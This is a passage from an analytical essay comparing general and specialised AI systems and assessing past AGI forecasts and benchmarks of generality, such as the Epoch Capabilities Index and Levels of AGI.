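The description of this version of Gemini as "general-purpose" needs some qualification. Luong and Lockhart say that DeepMind gave it more training on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, supplied a collection of good solutions and added hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. The problems differ from year to year, so the seven-point gain is weaker evidence than the fact that DeepMind no longer needed translators or days of computation.

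In July 2026 an AI system got full marks at the maths Olympiad for the first time. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 and was the lightest in its family of models. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and RedNote said the rules banned human help.

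The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports in *Наздогнав людей* that only seven of the 666 students matched that score. It also describes an informal test in which the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. Das reported that all four scored the full 42 points. Once general and specialised systems both get full marks, the contest can no longer show which approach is better. GPT-6 Astra, which did well on FrontierMath's harder problems, also writes software and operates computers.

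Specialised systems may still need less computing power. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) describes TongGeometry, which works only on geometry and combines a neural network with logical search. Its developers say it outperformed American competitors in less than half the time and on simpler hardware. It can also invent problems, three of which appeared in 2024 in a Chinese team-selection exam and a leading American contest.

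### Proteins, weather, chess and driving

Finance, programming and mathematics suit language models because people write down most of the relevant knowledge. Specialised systems were much more competitive in fields where the important data are not text.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in CASP, a contest whose organisers withhold newly measured structures until the predictions are in. The program compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Biology textbooks could not have supplied the same information because they do not list the coordinates of the atoms.

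GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model that DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds that prediction back in. Forty such steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European weather centre that produces that forecast began running its own machine-learning model alongside it in 2025.

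In chess, the specialised program's advantage comes from speed. Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player, uses a small neural network to judge positions and can examine millions of them per second on an ordinary computer. A language model runs a much larger network to produce each word, so it cannot search nearly as widely. It could, however, call Stockfish or write a chess program.

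Self-driving cars have to react within a fraction of a second, and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo built its driverless taxi service on software made for driving, which uses data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model, built on Gemini, that writes the car's planned path as text. They reported good results, but EMMA could process only a few camera frames, did not use radar or laser data, and needed a lot of computation. It got its general knowledge of the world from Gemini's pretraining, whereas Drexler had expected a car to get such knowledge from separate components.

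A general network can also learn from these kinds of data, as Gato did with robot control. But somebody would have to collect the data and pay for the training, and the larger network would cost more to run for every forecast or car journey. If the specialised program already works, a developer has little reason to do this unless the task also needs general knowledge. Driving sometimes does, for example when a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

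### What counts as one system

Most of the systems in these comparisons are partly general and partly specialised.

| System | General part | Part built for the field | Needed for a new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | Training on general text | Training on financial text | A new collection of text and a new training run |
| o1-ioi | The o1 model | Extra training and selection software | New training and new software |
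| o3 | The whole model | A simple rule for choosing 50 answers | A new prompt |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | A language model and a general learning method | Formal languages, geometry software and human translators | New training, and answers a computer can check |
| Gemini at the 2025 Olympiad | The Gemini model | Extra training, sample solutions and hints | New hints and samples, perhaps new training |

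The same trained model, o1-ioi, could look mediocre or worthy of a gold medal depending on how its programs were selected and how many were submitted. When OpenAI submitted 50 of them at random, the average score was 156. Selection software raised that to 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362 without any selection.

Tools cause a similar difficulty. If a chatbot calls Stockfish, the user gets excellent chess from a general product, but the skill is in a narrow program. Defenders of general models and defenders of specialised ones can therefore both cite the result in their favour.

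Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, also makes it harder to separate specialised systems from general ones. The small model may do one job cheaply, but much of its skill comes from the general model. It may also lose some of the general model's range. In Guo and colleagues' financial tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.5%, while two smaller models distilled from it scored 31.3% and 13.1%.

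Even a single network can contain specialised parts. Drexler cites a translation system in which a managing component sends pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small sub-networks. The developers trained all the parts together as one network, and the sub-networks came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them. Drexler saw this as evidence that division of labour is natural. But if the parts are treated as separate services, almost any large model would confirm the services view, and no result could count against it.

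A fair comparison should set a boundary before the test, report scores with and without outside tools, and record how much human work it would take to move the system to another task. By that last measure, o3 was much more general than o1-ioi, even though both were OpenAI language models that could write and run code.

### When specialisation pays

A specialised system makes most sense when the task is stable, the volume is high and good training data exist outside the text that general models learn from. Lower cost alone can also justify one. Suppose a general model classifies a document for one cent, while a small specialised model does it for a tenth of a cent but costs $180,000 to build. The small model saves 0.9 cents per document, so it pays for itself after 20 million documents, a volume that a news agency might reach but a small law firm would not.

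If a new general model becomes more accurate than a specialised system after a year, the system's owner has only that year to recover the investment. This was a serious risk in programming and mathematics, where general models improved quickly. The risk is lower for a task like sorting headlines, where a small model is already accurate and further gains would be worth little.

Drexler expected separate systems for different tasks, but he underestimated how much of the cost those tasks could share. Suppose training a system from scratch costs 10 units per task, while a general model costs 500 units to train once and 1 unit to adapt to each task. For ten tasks, separate systems cost 100 units and the general model costs 510. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost 1,000 units and the general model costs 600. Drexler's services model would have been a better forecast if pretraining on text had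 transferred as poorly as training on Atari games did.

Other parts of *Reframing Superintelligence* describe the agent products of 2026 fairly well. These products commonly give a general model access to tools such as a web browser, a search engine and a place to run code. The model breaks a request into smaller tasks and may pass some of them to other agents, much as Drexler's coordinating services would. But those agents are often copies of the same model with different instructions, so a product can divide work among agents without using specialised networks.

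Drexler also expected some services to build new ones when no existing service covered a task. General models now do this on a small scale when they write code. The slow checking programs that o3 wrote were narrow tools for a single problem, and the games that Fable 5.2 wrote for Mollick's keyboard were equally specific. Drexler expected automated research and development systems made up of many narrower services to do this work, but in each case one general model did it.

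## How forecasts that relied on the distinction turned out

Unlike Drexler, many forecasters gave dates, or at least named tasks they thought only a general machine would do. Some were wrong about when abilities would arrive, and others were wrong about the order. Some chose milestones so vague that people still disagree about whether they have been reached. A forecaster can make one of these mistakes without the others, so a missed date does not show that all the reasoning behind the forecast was bad.

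### AI-complete tasks

Chess once seemed to require general intelligence. Researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the principles behind great chess would apply to all other intelligent behaviour, according to a history of the field that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 40 years, and the computer that succeeded did not have general intelligence.

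Simon predicted the order of progress better than its timing. In 1960 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which was far too early. But he also expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, and machines did learn to write essays and code before they could do most manual work.

By the 1980s, Fanya Montalvo had given the name "AI-complete" to tasks that supposedly require general AI, by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others. Erik Mueller made the same claim about AI problems in a 1987 doctoral thesis, but nobody has proved it. The claim is plausible for the Turing test, because a judge can put almost any problem into a conversation, but much less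 plausible for the other tasks people listed as AI-complete.

The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, listed seeing and understanding language as well as a person does as examples of "AI-complete" problems, meaning ones that can't be solved without human-level AI. Other people added driving and working out which sense of a word a writer means. Systems that few people called general have since done several of these tasks, at least partly. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before Elon Musk said that self-driving required solving real-world AI. On one test of word senses, networks fine-tuned for the task got about three-quarters of the answers right, while GPT-3, a far broader system, did little better than chance.

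Judging forecasts about machine translation depends heavily on the standard used. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of the field, gave the example of a boy who finds his toy box "in the pen". A translator has to know that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens to see that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need encyclopaedic knowledge to translate well, and that this was out of reach. Muehlhauser recounts that six years later a US advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.

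In 2016 Google switched its translation service to a neural network. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors than in the old system's output on several language pairs. The network only translated, and it was good enough for everyday use. It still made mistakes that understanding the story would have prevented. Nobody had said in advance how good the translation had to be, so a defender of Bar-Hillel could say that real translation arrived only with general language models.

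Work on translation helped produce general systems, though not in the way Mueller's claim suggests. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a design for translation, and OpenAI then used it for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The design also worked for other tasks, although a network trained to translate could still only translate.

The Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, were a more precise test. He named them after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a typical schema, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to identify what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. Levesque expected a program to need knowledge of the world to choose correctly.

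In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right. GPT-2 reached about 71% in 2019. Later that year RoBERTa, a pretrained network from Facebook, reached 90% after researchers fine-tuned it on some 40,000 similar sentences. The fine-tuned version could only choose between two options. GPT-3 got between 88% and 90% without fine-tuning. Nearly half of the test sentences had been in its training data in some form, though excluding the suspect ones barely lowered the score. Some of the test's original proponents later accepted that machines had beaten it, but did not accept that the machines had acquired common sense. As with chess, it was easier to build a program that could do the task without general intelligence than its proposers had thought.

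### The 2008 debate over content and architecture

In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated where general ability comes from.

Hanson thought an AI's capability comes mostly from content, meaning a large stock of facts, skills and special-purpose methods that takes a long time to build. He admired Cyc, a project that had paid people since 1984 to write common-sense facts in a logical language. If capability does come mostly from content, many groups will add to the stock and trade parts of it, and no single project is likely to get far ahead.

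Yudkowsky put more weight on a few insights into architecture, the basic design of a mind. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet people can do things that chimpanzees cannot begin to do. A modest change in design might therefore make a mind far more general. A machine with the right design could gather its own knowledge, and a small team that found it might overtake everyone else very quickly. He thought Cyc's entries were little more than labels, with most of the knowledge left out.

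Large pretrained models support Yudkowsky's view of how machines get their knowledge. GPT-3 learned what it knew from text, using a fairly simple design and one training objective, and much the same design later worked for images and robot control. People entered knowledge into Cyc by hand for decades, but it never became a general system.

But people still had to write enormous quantities of the content, and models remained weak where it was scarce. This supports Hanson, as does the way the industry developed. Models improved over several years, no small team leapt ahead, and rival companies stayed fairly close because they could copy each other's methods.

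Pretraining combined content and architecture, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had treated as alternatives. A good design was easy to copy but of little use without the data. Neither gave a date for general AI in this exchange that would settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario involved machines that redesign themselves, so slower progress by human engineers does not refute it.

### The AGI-09 survey

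Researchers at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009 did give dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey that asked 21 participants about four milestones. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked in research organisations or companies. All but four were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts warns in *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than most about when human-level AI will arrive.

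| Milestone | Closest result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, aged about eight | GPT-4 passed much harder school exams in 2023 |
| Pass the Turing test | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a person in 73% of five-minute conversations in 2025 |
| Do Nobel-quality science | AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Go beyond the human level | Models exceed people in many areas but not in all |

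The median participant in the survey *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. One participant, reading the survey's chart in a 2010 blog post, reported that 42% expected a pass within ten to twenty years and 38% expected third-grade ability in that time. If the 2025 result counts as a pass, the median participant's 50% date was about 15 years too late, and the 42% were right.

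The 2025 result may not count as a pass, because when some participants asked which version of the test was meant, the researchers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. In 2014, the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had already claimed that it passed by fooling 33% of judges. Scott Aaronson objected in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* that Turing had only predicted that machines would fool judges 30% of the time by 2000, and never made that the pass mark. Depending on the rules used, the milestone was reached in 2014, in 2025 or not yet.

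The order in which participants expected the milestones is more informative than the dates they predicted. They agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or together with another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the other three. The disagreement surprised the researchers, because machines that developed in the same order as children would hold conversations long before they did Nobel-quality science.

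Two participants thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test. They argued that to pass as human, a machine has to hide its superior abilities and fake human irrationality, which doesn't help in science. The 2025 experiment fits this argument. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of young person, but only 36% of the time without that instruction.

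Whether these two participants were right about the order depends on what counts as reaching each milestone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after the five-minute Turing test was passed but before any accepted pass of a long one. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but proving a hypothesis that had been open for 167 years meets at least as high a standard. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. If a narrow tool counts as doing science, the scientific milestone came much earlier, since AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020 and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

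Another participant said that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing, without being as intelligent as a third grader. That was a very good forecast, as language models passed school exams years before they could reliably count the objects in a picture.

The participants were less accurate about how general AI would be built. Most favoured combining several approaches, and none of the specific techniques listed, including neural networks, had strong support. They also thought spending $100 billion a year would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. The breadth of later models came mainly from one approach, neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which required a great deal of money for computing power. However, most participants correctly thought robotics was probably unnecessary.

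### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

The forecasting website Metaculus tried to avoid vague milestones by writing exact tests. Since 2020 it has asked when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should be able to pass.

| Test | Closest result | Why it may not count |
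|---|---|---|
| A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | GPT-4.5 in 2025 | The conversations lasted five minutes, and the contest no longer runs |
| 90% on a version of the Winograd schemas | GPT-3 scored up to 89.7% in 2020 | It fell just short, and many of the sentences are on the web |
| A score in the top quarter on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 scored about 700 out of 800 in 2023 | The rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
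| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | An OpenAI program found all the rooms in 2018 | It needed thousands of hours of play and was trained on that game |

One unified system has to pass all four tests. Under the rules, it should be able to discuss its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report on its progress during the game. This prevents a developer from bundling four narrow programs together, the weakness that Adams and colleagues had seen in their own roadmap. However, a developer could still fine-tune one network on all four tests, which would produce a unified system with very little breadth.

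According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met all four tests except the Atari game. But he credited each of the three passes to a different model. As the AGI Society argued in another context, one system can't necessarily do everything that several can do between them. Newer models could very probably pass the first three tests by any sensible reading, but someone would still have to run the tests on one system and show that its training data met the SAT rule.

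Forecast dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that Metaculus estimates of the time until general AI fell from about 50 years to about five. Around the time of GPT-4's release in 2023, a forum post was titled *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*. Two years later, the weak AGI question was still open. A 2026 Metaculus listing gave a median of June 2028. A later listing, from after mid-May, showed the question still open, with a median of September 2027 and half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

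The expected date moved back from about 2025 to 2028 while models improved enormously. The most likely reason is the exact wording of the tests. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes trying *Montezuma's Revenge* with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. The tester concluded that Operator met the intent of the Atari test but struggled with the exact challenge, partly because of odd weaknesses in its vision. Developers also have little commercial reason to arrange a test on a 1984 video game, so the expected date now depends partly on whether forecasters think anyone will run one.

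Games turned out to be harder for language models than many written tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 first finished *Pokémon Red*, a children's game, in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. General models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad ten months earlier. Anyone who expected the Atari game to be the easy part of the Metaculus question got the order wrong.

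### How the wording changes the date

Surveys of experts have also produced forecasts that were wrong or are hard to judge. The earliest survey, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The first group was clearly wrong. The second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and whether they were nearly right depends on what "adult human intelligence" means.

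Later surveys often asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but the phrase has had more than one definition. Open Philanthropy quotes a 2014 version that requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The large surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the first definition decades before the second.

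Even with a fixed definition, forecasts at first moved in the wrong direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date for a 50% chance of AI meeting that definition moved from 2062 to 2076. GPT-3 appeared the next year. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

The 2023 survey also asked some respondents when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines beating people at every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Most of the gap seems to come from whether respondents were thinking about tasks or jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that different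 framings of one definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, but they explain this gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is a poor explanation because the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

Differences in how AGI is defined do not fully explain why forecasts differ. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defines AGI as beating the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. In most respects that is easier than the standard in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was beating everyone at every task more cheaply. Yet the panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050, three years later than the researchers' forecast. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) compares LEAP's forecast with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts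 "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its own forecasts every year, and it marked two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Nobody can grade its AGI forecast in the same way until it states what would count as AGI.

### Legg's date and Hassabis's date

DeepMind's founders have each defined AGI, but their definitions differ. Shane Legg uses a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal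 AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. Hassabis's estimate points to late 2028 or 2029, which is earlier than Legg's for the same milestone. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Someone who compared only the headlines would conclude that Legg expects AGI a year or two before Hassabis does, because Legg's 2027 date is for minimal AGI.

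Recent experience gives some reason to take such dates seriously. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Experienced forecasters and AI researchers had mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. What the leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. But those forecasts concerned particular abilities over short periods, and small timing errors on clear milestones are weak evidence that forecasts of a disputed milestone will be accurate.

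Hassabis has proposed a clearer test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would try to work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. It would be hard to dismiss a success as something the system had read, but a failure might only reflect a lack of data, because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from.

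## Measures of generality that forecasters can use

Forecasters can forecast progress towards AGI without first settling what AGI is, by predicting a number such as a model's place on an index or the length of the tasks it can finish. Some of these numbers are better suited to forecasting than others.

A good measure of generality predicts results on tests that nobody has run yet. Someone publishes it under rules fixed in advance, so that a forecast can be resolved on a set date. Developers can't easily raise it by training a model for the test itself, as they could with all four parts of the Metaculus question. It also puts models from different years on one scale. Most benchmarks fail to do this because models soon get nearly everything right, which leaves better models no room to score higher. None of the leading candidates does well on all four criteria.

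### How many scores become one

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Researchers have since applied the same kind of analysis to language models' benchmark scores.

They start with the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, that combination captures this share of the variation:

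`share = (1 + (K - 1) · r) / K`

If each pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the common factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73%, of the variance in models' standardised scores. If the ten were unrelated, the share would be 10%, the same as any one benchmark contributes. A large share means that a single dimension summarises most of the differences between models.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analyzed two public leaderboards, one covering 1,232 models, and found a factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a later study by Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the share at about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports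 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a group of leading models.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed only 29 models and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The factors overlapped. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the correlation of comprehension with reasoning as 0.51 and with language modelling as 0.43, so models that were better at comprehension tended to be better at the other two.

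While these studies describe existing scores, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses scores to predict how stronger models will do on other tasks. It reduces benchmark scores to a few dimensions, the first of which captures about 80% of the variation, and uses weaker models to estimate how those dimensions relate to performance on the other tasks. For example, this method could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. This is good evidence that a common factor can forecast a model's results on tests it has not yet taken. Forecasting a future model's results also requires predicting its score on that factor.

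A strong common factor doesn't show that models contain a single mechanism for general ability. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything. That alone makes any two benchmarks correlate, just as height and vocabulary correlate in a school because older pupils have more of both. Models also share much of their training text.

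A forecaster may not care about the mechanism as long as the pattern lasts, but Krakauer found signs that the pattern was weakening. On four benchmarks, the factor's share peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. But the 64% comes from only four models. The 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* comes from a more recent group of models, so the factor has probably weakened less than Krakauer found.

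### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken every test, and that rarely happens. Hardly anyone runs an old model on a new benchmark, or a new model on a benchmark it would ace. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way around this, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale:

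`score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-α_b · (C_m - D_b)))`

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% because a benchmark cannot distinguish between models that all fail it or all master it.

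Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style sentences, at 0 and its slope at 1. They estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula therefore gives GPT-4 a score of 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 93%. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score about 3% and GPT-5 about 65%. The same 1.05-unit difference in ability produces a gap of ten points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder benchmark.

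The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If GPT-4 and a newer model were never tested on the same benchmark, they can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula's predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

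The published index, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks.

On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A straight-line extension of that trend reaches about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues tested the same method from September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, because reasoning models arrived just then. The small error is a respectable result, since they deliberately chose a difficult starting date.

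The index is less useful for predicting when models will master a particular new benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, but those same scores were used to make the estimates. Nearly every model scores close to zero on a very hard new benchmark, so its difficulty is hard to estimate from the data, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate it. A forecaster could therefore predict the index for 2028 correctly and still be badly wrong about which tests models will have passed by then.

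Forecasters need a measure that spans several years to tell whether progress is speeding up, and the index has become a standard choice. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled from about April 2024. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded partly from the index that capabilities were again advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and gave a range of about 1.3 to three times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

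When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on invented data that contained none, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI also notes that the measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training. The rate of progress in those fields could double without changing elsewhere.

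### What one number hides

Two models with the same index score can have quite different abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A separate analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham found that the second most important dimension in the benchmark data was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness". This dimension may help explain why Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index but differed by 17 points on Epoch's own work.

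The score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight, even with no change in the models. A developer can also raise its model's score by training heavily for the kinds of test in the collection, without improving the model at work the tests leave out. Using 41 benchmarks makes it harder to train for all of them, but that offers little protection if most of them test similar skills.

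Epoch AI acknowledges that a model built for one field can score low on the index even if it is the best in the world at its task. That is reasonable for a measure of general ability, but forecasters relying on the index would have had little warning of AlphaFold 2.

Even the distance between two scores is hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like those on a thermometer. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. A straight line on the index therefore does not establish that ability has risen steadily.

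The scale also has no point that marks the breadth of human abilities. People and models would rank the same tasks differently by difficulty, and the index cannot represent both rankings because it assigns each test a single difficulty.

### Levels and profiles

Grading breadth and performance separately preserves some of the information that a single number loses. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes grading performance by comparison with people, and breadth by whether that performance holds for a narrow set of tasks or a wide range of non-physical ones.

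| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the top 10% of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
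| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The scheme clarifies disagreements by rating breadth and performance separately. If one person calls a chatbot general because it tries almost anything, and another disagrees because it does much of it badly, both can be right. But to reach a level of general AI, a system has to meet the standard on most of a wide range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not set a fixed list of tasks. They thought a suitable benchmark would have to keep changing. So nobody can resolve a forecast that a model will reach "Competent AGI" by 2028 until somebody chooses the tasks, and that choice could easily decide the result.

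In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality on a five-level scale, from a single specialised task to the full human range. They grade autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity separately, so a chatbot could rank high on generality and low on autonomy, and a driverless car the reverse. The grades are useful for describing a product, but they are too coarse to show progress from one year to the next, and two judges could grade the same system differently.

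*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published in October 2025, is closer to a measure that forecasters can use. It lists ten abilities from a long-standing theory of human intelligence, describes tests for each, and weights each at 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
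| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. It would be a poor forecast to assume that this rate will continue and bring the total to 100% in early 2029. Mathematics and reading have reached their maximum and cannot add more, while the score for storing long-term memories did not move. If it stayed at zero, the total could never pass 90%, however fast the other abilities improved. A forecaster would do better to predict when each ability will reach its maximum and use the latest of those dates.

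The profile also shows where a workaround may hide a product's weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that putting a huge amount of text in a model's prompt can make up for its lack of lasting memory, but this is expensive and does not let the model learn from months of work in one job.

The weights are equal for convenience, so speed counts as much as reasoning, although an employer might be willing to wait an extra minute for a correct answer. The definition also covers cognitive abilities rather than whole jobs, so a model with a high total might still do badly at the open-ended research tasks that Epoch sets.

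### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI

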